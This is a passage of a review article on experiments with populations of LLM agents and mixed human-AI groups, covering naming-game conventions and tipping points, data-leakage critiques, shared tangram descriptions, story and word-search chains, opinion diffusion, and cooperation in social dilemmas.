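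Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold even for people. The threshold varies much more among LLMs. In the 2026 benchmark, a minority of 20% could overturn the convention in two models, five models needed 30% or more, and in two others no minority of any size tested was enough. The existence of a tipping point seems to carry over between people and most models, but its size does not.

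### Whether the models are reproducing known experiments

Studies of the naming game are probably in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing published results. If data leakage (testing a model on material it saw in training) has occurred, an observer can't tell from a population's convergence on a name whether its members are working out a convention or following a pattern they learned from the literature.

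Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by showing its rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked each model whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Replacing the letters with meaningless strings, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had done in some runs, would not hide such a familiar structure.

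Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the simulation code that, after a match, removes every name from an agent's stock except the one that matched. They say this makes later matches on that name trivially likely.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original team defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game and points out that it cannot produce group-wide agreement by itself. Different pairs match on different names at first, so if every agent stuck to its first success, the population would stay divided. The same reasoning applies to leakage. When the team asked models whether they faced one player or a population, every answer was one player. A model that applied the textbook advice for two players would stick to its first match and hinder wider agreement.

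The reply's other evidence is stronger. If the agents were only reproducing the known result that such games converge, they would have kept the established name, but committed minorities overturned it. There is also no obvious published result from which Llama 3.1 could have learned to abandon Q for M.

The tests show that models recognise the game, but not that recognition drives their choices. Barrie and Törnberg still have a good case against using the agents as stand-ins for people. If a model has learned from reports of human experiments, its agreement with those experiments is weak evidence of how people would behave in a new one. (They note that prior knowledge can affect people too, since economics students are more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.) The objection matters less when the agents themselves are the subject of study, because agents that coordinate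 as a result of their training still coordinate. But they might do so less well at work, where nothing indicates that they are playing a coordination game.

### Larger populations and uneven networks

Results from experiments with 24 agents may also not hold for larger deployments. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word in pairs such as "tall" and "short", given every possible memory. They could then simulate very large populations without calling the model at every step.

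As populations grew, they settled on the same word more often, and beyond a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose that word. This size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Populations sometimes settled on a word that individual agents did not favour. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" initially leaned towards "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

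Chance explains the difference between small and large groups. In a small one, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome. In a large one, luck in one part of the population cancels luck in another, and what remains is the model's systematic tilt. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

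dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

The first term is the number of agents leaving state k, and the second is the number arriving. The equation is deterministic, so populations with the same starting conditions reach the same outcome. One could therefore conclude from a sandbox of 24 agents that either of two conventions might win, even though a deployment of thousands would produce the same one every time.

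Group size has a similar effect on people. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, asked 1,480 people to label unfamiliar shapes, in pairs or in groups of up to 50. Separate pairs had only 6% of their labels in common, while separate groups of 50 had about half. In a large group, several people are likely to think of a popular label such as "crab" independently, which gives it enough early support to spread. Agents share this mechanism only partly, because the labels that spread among people start out popular, whereas a population of agents can settle on a word that its members initially disfavoured.

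*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a regularity counts as a norm only if similar groups can settle on different versions of it. By that test, a word that every large population settles on is not a norm. It reflects the tendencies of one model and might well change if people with other tendencies joined.

The simulations above let any agent meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) placed simulated agents on networks where most had only a few contacts. The winning word rarely changed, but agreement took up to 12 times longer on the sparsest networks. In Centola and Baronchelli's human experiment, groups where each person had four random contacts never reached a global convention. Most LLM populations with the same number of contacts did, though they had up to 100,000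 rounds to do so.

The tipping point depended heavily on the dissenters' positions in the network. In the most uneven network, the typical tipping point was 3% when dissenters held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. A person or agent who writes to everyone in a mixed network may therefore have influence out of proportion to their share of the membership.

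The size of the committed group needed to change a convention also depends on the alternative it promotes. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed group of 3% could move a simulated DeepSeek population from one emotion word to another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. A small group could sometimes reach an otherwise difficult target by first moving the population to a third word, but fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct route.

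### People and agents describing the same shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in the same groups. All 24 members of a group saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made from seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired them at random, and each wrote one English sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were, which also set their pay. The people were recruited from Chinese universities and had passed a test of written English. They knew that AI agents might be taking part, but not how many.

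Chen and colleagues measured consensus strength as the average similarity across all pairs of members in the last round, with 1 meaning that everyone wrote the same thing. They scored similarity using a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

| Agent share | People | Agents | Human–agent pairs | Consensus strength | Change from people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
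| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 23% | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 46% | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 52% | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 39% | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The most general finding from agent-only sandboxes is that conventions form without central direction. In mixed groups, this held up well at the lowest and highest shares of agents but only weakly in between. When agents held a third or half of the seats, groups agreed less than all-human groups did.

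The exact shape of this curve is uncertain because the paper tested only one group at each share of agents. Another group of 21 people and 3 agents might have agreed less than the people-only group. The paper's significance tests cannot rule this out, because members of a group influence one another and so are not 24 independent trials.

The dip at one third has more support than the other points. Chen and colleagues ran two more groups at that share with the same model but different instructions, and neither had clearly stronger consensus. In Jones and colleagues' picture game, mixed pairs also did worse than human-only or agent-only pairs. A dip would also make sense if people and agents describe the figure differently, since average similarity should then be lowest where human–agent pairs are common.

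The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the recovery at 75%. Pairs of agents made up 55% of all pairs in that group, so some of its strong consensus was just agents agreeing with one another. The experiment did not include an all-agent group, which would have shown how strongly agents agree when no people are present. The effect of adding people to an agent society is therefore still unmeasured for this task.

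### Why people moved towards the agents

Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's were, presumably because the agents all ran on the same model. An agent-only group could thus appear to have built a convention when its members had mostly started with one. Similarly, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared 45 pairs of agents with human pairs on a tangram task and found that the agents could succeed without forming the partner-specific agreements that people make about what to call things.

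Agents' behaviour also changed less than people's during the game. In the first 20 rounds, people borrowed more from their partners' sentences than agents did. Both groups borrowed less and repeated themselves more as the game went on. A person who met several agents in a row would see much the same description each time, and would be paid more for matching it.

Chen and colleagues compared each member's last description with the other side's first ones to see who had moved. In the group with three agents, the agents appeared to move further towards the people than the people moved towards them, although three agents are too few to be sure. In the other mixed groups, the people moved further.

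After the game, participants reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale when they took the partner to be AI. They were more willing when the description was close to the group's average, which Chen and colleagues interpret as pressure to conform. In the group with 18 agents, participants were instead more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took to be AI. But people in that group reported less agreement with the final description than people in the group with three agents.

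That is consistent with people gradually giving in to a majority they did not much like. The evidence is thin, since only six people were in the 75% group and the increase in conformity pressure between groups was not statistically significant. People also gave their ratings afterwards, so what they said about adopting a sentence may differ from what they did during the game.

### Whose words and whose ideas

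Agents influenced wording when they made up a smaller share of the group than they needed to influence ideas. Chen and colleagues took the words and ideas that lasted to the end of the game, looked at their first few rounds of use, and scored the agents' contribution from 0 to 1. They adjusted for group size, so 0.5 means that agents and people contributed equally per head. When agents were a third of the group, they scored 0.607 for words and about 0.36 for ideas. When they were 75% of the group, they scored 1 for ideas, meaning that every idea that lasted had spread through agents first.

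The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents reached similar levels of consensus on very different descriptions. With few agents, people and agents converged on something like a sitting rabbit. With many, they listed triangles and squares. Another language model rated the final descriptions from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

| Quality of the description | 12.5% agents | 75% agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the figure to something real | 0.80 | 0.05 |
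| Treats the figure as a whole | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Describes an action or scene | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Two other models gave ratings with the same pattern. Noisy ratings are unlikely to explain such a large difference, although a single group at each share could have settled on an unusual description by chance. Chen and colleagues argue from earlier research on conversation that compact comparisons are easier to remember and reuse than lists of parts, but they did not test whether newcomers found the agent-led descriptions harder to learn. Measuring only consensus strength would have missed the main difference between these two groups.

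### Changing the agents

Chen and colleagues also changed how the agents behaved while keeping their share at one third. When agents were told to imitate their partners, consensus did not change significantly, but the agents' influence on ideas fell relative to their influence on words. When agents were told to stick to their own descriptions, their relative influence on ideas more than doubled and consensus fell by a further 9.6%.

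These stubborn agents are the closest the experiment came to a committed minority. They made up more than 25% of the group, the share that was enough to overturn a convention among people, but they weakened agreement instead of winning everyone over. The comparison is loose because the agents were there before any convention existed, and their instructions still let them make small changes. Members could also write any sentence they liked, which leaves more room for partial agreement than a choice between two letters. A proper test would let a mixed group settle on a description, then introduce dissenters, some human and some AI.

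Replacing the model had a larger effect than rewriting its instructions. The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With the 7-billion-parameter version, consensus in groups that were one third agents rose from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly above the level in people-only groups. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's inconsistent wording from round to round, which left people free to converge among themselves.

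At the same agent share, changing the model changed consensus by almost as much as the full range across the five original groups. The shares at which agents help, disrupt or take over probably apply only to the original model. Newer models might be more consistent and influence others more strongly, or they might adapt to people more readily. Networks that combine agents from several companies could also behave differently, because those agents may not start with the same description.

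## Stories, word searches and opinions passed through networks

The tangram game rewarded members for agreeing, so a group succeeded by losing variety. In creative work or public debate, the same loss can be harmful. Unlike the tangram experiment, three others ran AI-only groups alongside human-only and mixed ones. Their members received stories, guesses or opinions from one another and passed on their own versions.

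*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about AI and creativity often confuse novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far one work departs from earlier ones, and diversity is how much the works in a set differ from each other. AI can raise one while lowering the other. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that stories written with AI ideas seemed more creative to readers but were more alike. Comparing separate stories cannot show what happens when people and agents build on each other's work for many rounds.

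### Stories on a grid

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) set up a 5×5 grid in which every position started with the same short story about John, who can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it indoors. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring stories, chose one and elaborated on it. The new version then went to the neighbours. People contributed only once and did not know that AI might have written some of the stories. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

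The paper describes the mixed network as half people and half agents, but its totals imply that people made 254 contributions and agents made 371, or 59%.

A separate group of 100 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. To measure diversity, the researchers represented each story by the words it contained, giving less weight to words that were common across all the stories. They then calculated

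diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of stories

for each block of five rounds. Two stories with the same plot could therefore count as different if their wording differed.

| Network | Average creativity | Change in creativity | Average diversity | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.823 | – |
| AI only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.880 | −0.034 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.860 | +0.098 |

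The AI-only network was the most diverse in the first five rounds, when the mixed network was about as diverse as the human-only one. By the last five, the mixed network was the most diverse. If both changed steadily, the averages imply that AI-only diversity fell from about 0.90 to 0.86 while mixed diversity rose from about 0.81 to 0.91, with the two crossing around round 16. Stopping after ten rounds or averaging over all 25 would have put the AI-only network first. The mixed network never had an advantage in average creativity, scoring slightly below people alone.

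A larger experiment by the same team, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, involved 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. It also found that AI-only networks began with high creativity and diversity and then lost much of their diversity. But this time the mixed networks combined high creativity with the highest diversity across the rounds, instead of starting low and catching up. The first experiment's 625 contributions per condition would fill exactly one network of each type, so the mixed network's slow start may have been chance. Both experiments found that AI-only networks declined and mixed networks eventually led, so those results are better supported.

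Mixing changed how both people and agents wrote, so the mixed networks were not simply an average of two fixed populations. People in them wrote more diverse stories than people in human-only networks did. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, a conference abstract by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, adds that agents also stayed more diverse when they interacted with people.

### Why the agents' stories became alike

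In the first experiment, words from the original story such as "John", "cat" and "keys" lasted until the final round only in the all-human network. Agents soon dropped them, which probably explains their early lead in diversity, because a group that keeps rewriting one story about John will produce similar texts. But the agents then drifted towards the same themes, and words such as "dreams", "danced" and "celestial" persisted. Shiiku and colleagues argue that mixed networks did well because agents supplied new material while people preserved parts of the stories they received.

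*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found nearly the opposite division of labour. Stories passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. Raters again found the all-AI stories more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the all-human ones. But the AI stories were far less diverse, at 0.19 against 0.53, and the gap was there from the first draft. Revision made the AI stories slightly more diverse and the human ones less so. Agents mostly reworded or elaborated on the text, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot.

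The different starting points may explain much of this. On the grid, everyone started with the same story, and people's work was similar because they tended to keep it. In the later experiment, each chain started with only a writing prompt, and the researchers compared separate chains with the same prompt. Agents tended to invent the same story independently. In two of the AI chains, for example, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter. The researchers also compared stories by meaning instead of vocabulary, and two revisions may be too few to reveal a decline that develops over 25 rounds.

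Copies of one model made similar choices in both experiments, but diversity fell steadily in only one. An AI-only group can start diverse and become more uniform, or be uniform from the beginning.

Li, Hu and colleagues also tested where people need to be to restore variety. They gave people one role in an otherwise all-AI chain and measured the diversity of the final stories:

| Role held by people | Diversity of final stories |
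|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human reviewers had no detectable effect on diversity, even though they commented twice on each story. The agents were free to ignore their feedback. Human plans had a lasting effect because the agents kept most of their elements, and human revisions lasted because no agent rewrote the story afterwards. People who only read the finished product may have even less influence. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gave readers texts that had passed through 100 rounds of AI rewriting and concluded that readers may not notice what the rewriting filtered out, or may even prefer the result.

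### Searching for a hidden word

Stories have no correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a loss of variety does any harm. The word-guessing game of Li, Marjieh and colleagues does have a correct answer. It builds on *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024), in which simple bots relayed guesses between people and modestly helped them find the easier words.

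Each player makes ten guesses at a hidden word, such as "compass", and sees a score after every guess:

score = 201.69 × cos(guess, hidden word)

The cosine compares two lists of numbers that represent how the words are used in a large body of text. It is 1 when the words are identical and lower when their uses are less similar. Players did not know the maximum score, so they had a reason to keep searching after finding the word. The next player received the best earlier guess and its score as a hint. A game had ten rounds, each with a new player, except in a separate condition where one person played all ten. In mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent, and each played about half the rounds.

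Li and colleagues averaged each round's best score over the game. Mixed groups averaged 87.8 and AI-only groups 65.3, with human-only groups in between. AI-only groups stalled after round 5 and gained 22 points from the first round to the last, while the other types of group gained 41 to 53. Human-only groups improved sharply in rounds 7 and 8 and had caught up with the mixed groups by rounds 9 and 10. The mixed groups' advantage over human-only groups was therefore speed, which would not matter to someone who cared only about the final answer.

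The agents stalled because they barely varied their search. Another model classified the guesses as close to the hint in 99% of AI-only rounds, however poor the hint was. People searched more widely when the hint had a low score than when it had a high one. Only 37% of the guesses in an AI-only game were distinct words, compared with 58% in a mixed game and 86% when one person played alone. Mixed groups performed best even though their guesses were not the most varied, presumably because a group nearing the answer should stop trying unrelated words.

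### What people and agents gained from each other

In mixed games, people tried more different words than they did in human-only groups but scored about the same. Agents tried more words and scored much higher than they did in agent-only groups. Li and colleagues describe this as mutual adaptation.

The agents may not have adapted much, though. An agent that always searches near its hint will find better words if people keep supplying better hints, and its guesses will be more varied if people keep moving the search to new areas. The paper reports search strategies only for mixed groups as a whole, so its results can't show whether the agents themselves changed strategy. In the traffic game, too, people improved the result while the agents behaved as before.

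The researchers also tested whether any mixture of different players would do as well, by combining Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.1.

| Group | Average best score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.3 |
| Both models | 72.8 |
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |

Adding a second model raised Gemini's score by about a third as much as adding people did, but the share of different words stayed at 37%. Variety among players therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the gain from adding people. Some of the rest came from people being better at this game than the agents. The gain from the second model is also less certain than its significance test suggests, because the test treats rounds of the same game as independent even though each round carries over a hint from the last.

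In the story networks, combining GPT and Claude similarly achieved some of the benefit of a mixed human and AI network. Agents in the AI-only word game scored no better when they saw all the earlier guesses, exchanged written advice or used a setting that made their output more random.

### Opinions about red meat

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a 5×5 grid to study disagreement over whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The top half of the grid began with statements that it does, and the bottom half with statements that it does not. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read three to five nearby statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. Agents running on Grok-4-Fast made up half of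 the mixed network.

Another model coded every statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no, or 0 for neutral. Polarization was the variance of these codes:

P = (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)²

Here z_i is the stance at position i, z̄ is the average stance, and N is the number of positions. P is 0 if everyone takes the same stance and 1 if the network splits evenly between yes and no. The researchers also measured neighbour agreement, the correlation between the stance at each position and the average stance of its neighbours.

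| Network | Runs | Final polarization | Final neighbour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only | 21 | 0.36 (95% interval 0.22–0.49) | 0.33 (0.13–0.51) |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended up the least polarized, but this is only weak evidence that agents help people find common ground. The human-only and mixed conditions ran only once each, and each network counts as roughly one observation, as each tangram group did.

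The reported statistics for the repeated AI-only runs imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs with identical instructions, which is larger than the 0.25 gap between the human-only and mixed networks. If networks with people in them vary as much, a second run of each could easily reverse the order by chance. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 20 runs of each type, which means recruiting around 4,000 people for the human-only condition alone. More AI-only runs would not help, because the uncertainty is mostly in the human-only and mixed conditions.

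People and agents also received different information. The researchers explained the set-up to the agents and showed them the neighbours' statements again while they were rewriting. Instructions can strongly affect results in this task. When the researchers asked agents for their own opinions instead of the group's, final polarization in AI-only networks rose from 0.36 to 0.57, a change almost as large as the gap between the human-only and mixed networks. Gaubert and colleagues rightly call their findings preliminary and present the experimental method as their main contribution. The method can track opinions through all three kinds of network, but the results so far establish only that networks of Grok agents become less polarized on this question.

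### When less disagreement is a loss

Low polarization can result from losing one side rather than from compromise. In the mixed network, statements that red meat is harmless disappeared, leaving only opposing and neutral ones. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variance formula to measure diversity and treats a fall in diversity as a failure, because agents that all think alike can't check one another's work.

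In one study, 25 agents discussed contested topics for ten rounds, using three small open models. Each of the 108 group runs had a matching solo run, in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. The groups ended with less variety than the solo agents in 98 of the 108 comparisons, and in 53 runs every agent that still took a side took the same one. But the solo agents also lost 44% of their variance on average. Much of what looks like social influence in an AI-only network may therefore be each agent drifting towards its model's usual position. The story and opinion experiments had no solo agents, so they cannot show how much of the agents' convergence was social.

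### Predicting a mixed group from an AI-only one

The mixed groups landed in almost every possible place relative to the other two:

| Measure | Position of the mixed group |
|---|---|
| Story diversity, first experiment, early rounds | About level with people, below AI |
| Story diversity, late rounds | Above both |
| Average word-game score | Above both |
| Word-game score, last two rounds | Level with people, above AI |
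| Share of different words guessed | Between the two |
| Opinion polarization, one run | Below both |

An AI-only result is therefore more useful for learning the agents' habits than for predicting how well a mixed group will do. If agents keep returning to the same themes or searching around a poor hint, people who behave differently may improve the outcome. Whether they do depends on their position. Human planners and revisers made the stories more diverse, but human reviewers had no detectable effect on diversity.

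Mixing two models in the sandbox could be an inexpensive first test. In both the story and word experiments, it moved the result in the same direction as adding people, but not as far. Long runs also matter, because the agents' stories looked most diverse before they converged, and their word searches improved before they stalled. These forecasts would need checking for newer models. For example, people would have less to add if a model responded to a poor hint by searching elsewhere.

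## Cooperation in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by contributing less, but everyone is worse off if they all do so. Agents in sandboxes often cooperate in these dilemmas, sometimes at rates close to people's. Researchers mostly study this with three games.

The simplest is the two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other, known as defecting.

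The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have 100 tokens each, and whatever they put in a common pot grows by half before they split it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 150. But a token in the pot returns only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it. If one player keeps all 100 while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 212.5 and the others with 112.5 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100.

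In the collective-risk game, players contribute to a shared pot that has a target and pays nothing back. If the group misses the target, players face a known probability of losing everything they kept. Researchers introduced the game to study collective decisions about climate change.

### The right curve from the wrong rules

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares agents with people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a large network. The human data come from Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 people on a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on an uneven network, where people had between 2 and 16. In each round, each person made one choice, to cooperate or defect, that applied to all their neighbours. Cooperators earned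 7 from each cooperating neighbour, defectors earned 10, and neither earned anything from a defecting neighbour, so someone with three cooperating neighbours and no others cooperating would earn 21 by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to about 30%. The uneven network made no difference, although theory suggested that it would promote cooperation. A few individuals cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, and many in fewer than 20%.

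People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. This effect was much less clear for people who had just defected, who may even have cooperated less when their neighbours cooperated more. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Neighbours' earnings had no visible effect.

The 2026 team, which includes two of the original researchers, gave LLM agents the same networks and payoffs. They called the choices "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected the agents' behaviour. Agents that know they are dealing with other agents might therefore act differently.

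The team first ran nine open models on the lattice. Cooperation varied greatly between them, and the team picked a version of Llama 4 because its results were closest to the human ones. This selection makes the similar average less impressive. Still, the model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off, and it cooperated at similar rates on the two networks.

The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets. In the shuffled versions, each player's neighbours changed every round.

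| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, shuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, shuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

On the fixed lattice, the agents differed from one another hardly more than chance would predict. If every agent had independently cooperated with a 29.1% chance in each of the 51 rounds, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of

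√(0.291 × 0.709 / 51) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points.

The observed figure was 6.9, so the 625 agents on the lattice behaved almost identically. The agents varied much more on the fixed uneven network, probably because they had different numbers of neighbours. This variation was closer to that seen among people, but it may have a different cause, because the number of neighbours had no clear effect on people's cooperation.

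The agents' decision rules also differed from people's. The team estimated how likely agents and people were to cooperate at each level of cooperation among their neighbours. On the lattice, these probabilities differed by an average of 39 percentage points after a player had cooperated and 22 points after a player had defected. Agents often reacted more sharply than people to changes in their neighbours' behaviour. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the gap after cooperation to 25 points. Giving agents personal details, such as being a high-school student, did not change the results much.

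### Why the error appears when something changes

Very different rules for when to cooperate can produce the same average cooperation rate. Suppose the members of a large population meet at random, and *x* is the share who cooperated in the last round. Each member cooperates with probability 0.24 + 0.2*x* under a mild rule and 0.06 + 0.8*x* under a strong one. Under either rule, the population settles at 30% cooperation, so a researcher who compared only the averages could not tell the rules apart.

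Now replace a fifth of the members with bots that always cooperate. If *y* is the cooperation rate among the remaining members, the overall rate is 0.2 + 0.8y. Under the strong rule,

y = 0.06 + 0.8(0.2 + 0.8y), which gives y ≈ 0.61.

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Cooperation among the remaining members | Mild rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 30% | 30% |
| A fifth are bots that always cooperate | 33% | 61% |
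| A fifth are bots that never cooperate | 29% | 17% |

These rules are invented, but they show why the Llama agents' sharper reactions matter. If people follow something like the mild rule and the agents simulating them follow the strong one, the simulation will match the human average exactly until someone adds a new kind of partner. It will then greatly exaggerate both the benefit of helpful bots and the damage from selfish ones. A matching average is therefore more useful for forecasting the same outcome in nearly the same conditions than for predicting the effect of new partners.

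### Fixed neighbours

Keeping people with the same neighbours is one way to change the conditions. In theory, it can protect cooperation by letting cooperators cluster and benefit from one another. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had missed this effect because cooperating paid too little. The theory predicts that cooperation will last only if

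b/c > k,

where b/c is the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost and k is the number of neighbours.

Rand and colleagues tested this with people arranged in a ring. With a ratio of 6 and two neighbours, cooperation among students stayed high for 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed but declined when positions were shuffled. In a larger online experiment with 1,163 people, cooperation held steady only where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. In those groups, cooperators clustered together and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. The effect may not be universal among humans, though. In an experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, cooperation fell even though the payoffs satisfied a general form of the condition. Rand and colleagues point out that that experiment ran each network only once.

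*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instructing both models to imitate people. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the payoffs. GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours were shuffled than when they were fixed, the opposite of the human result. Defectors earned more than cooperators in every condition, so cooperating agents lacked the advantage that clustering gave human cooperators. The paper is inconsistent about how much GPT-4 responded to payoffs, and both models are now obsolete.

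A later test used Llama 4 agents and a somewhat different game. People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed neighbours on both networks, though part of this gap may come from experience, because the same people played both versions in sequence. The Llama agents cooperated about 5 points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice but 5 points less on the uneven network. Fixed neighbours therefore do not reliably increase cooperation among LLMs, but GPT-4's reversal is not general either.

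When agents can choose their own connections, the effect of the starting network also depends on the model. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had groups of eight agents play a public goods game and then add or drop partners. Mistral agents always cooperated on all three starting networks, while Gemma 3 agents cooperated 19% of the time on one and 76% on another.

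### Giving the same at every level of risk

Agents can also cooperate when it makes no sense to. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five recent models. In each game, six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The group needed to contribute 120 units in total, so an equal share was 20.

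If a group meets the target exactly with equal shares, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect (1 − p) × 40, where p is the risk of losing everything. That is 36 at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk. Meeting the target therefore raises expected earnings only when the risk is above 50%. People seem to respond to this difference. Huynh and colleagues report that in the original human experiment, half the groups met the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

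GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units at every risk from 10% upwards. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, typically contributed about 35. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about as much when the risk was zero, even though contributing then only lost money. Strong risk aversion might explain contributing 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, but it doesn't explain contributing when there is no risk.

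When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified the more profitable strategy at each risk level, so they did not simply misunderstand the payoffs, but their contributions barely changed. Telling the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered had more effect. At zero risk, Claude's average contribution dropped from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from about 20 to 1.4. Both still contributed about 20 at a 10% risk. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed substantially less at a 10% risk (8 units) than at 90% (20 units).

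At a 90% risk, agents that reliably contribute their share can still fail with a partner that contributes less. Groups of six Gemini agents met the target every time, but they contributed almost exactly 120 units, which left no margin. Qwen agents tended to contribute 2 units a round and nothing in the last, and when one replaced a Gemini agent, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude agents could still meet the target after the same replacement because they contributed slightly more than they needed to.

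A person who held back at the end could do the same damage, and people often contribute less over repeated games. People might instead notice a shortfall and cover it. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who delegated their play to artificial agents met the target more often, so fixed habits may help when people choose them for the task. Their own experiment had no human players, so it does not show how a mixed group would do.

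### Three people and a bot

The experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* did have human players. Its 236 participants played ten rounds of the four-player public goods game described above, in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers varied two things independently, which made six versions:

- They labelled the bot as either a human or an AI.
- The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

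People in groups with a bot labelled as AI contributed only 0.4 tokens less on average (90% interval: 3.75 less to 2.95 more), although the researchers had expected the label to reduce cooperation. Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. A test that the researchers had not preregistered ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the analysis did not account for participants in the same group influencing one another.

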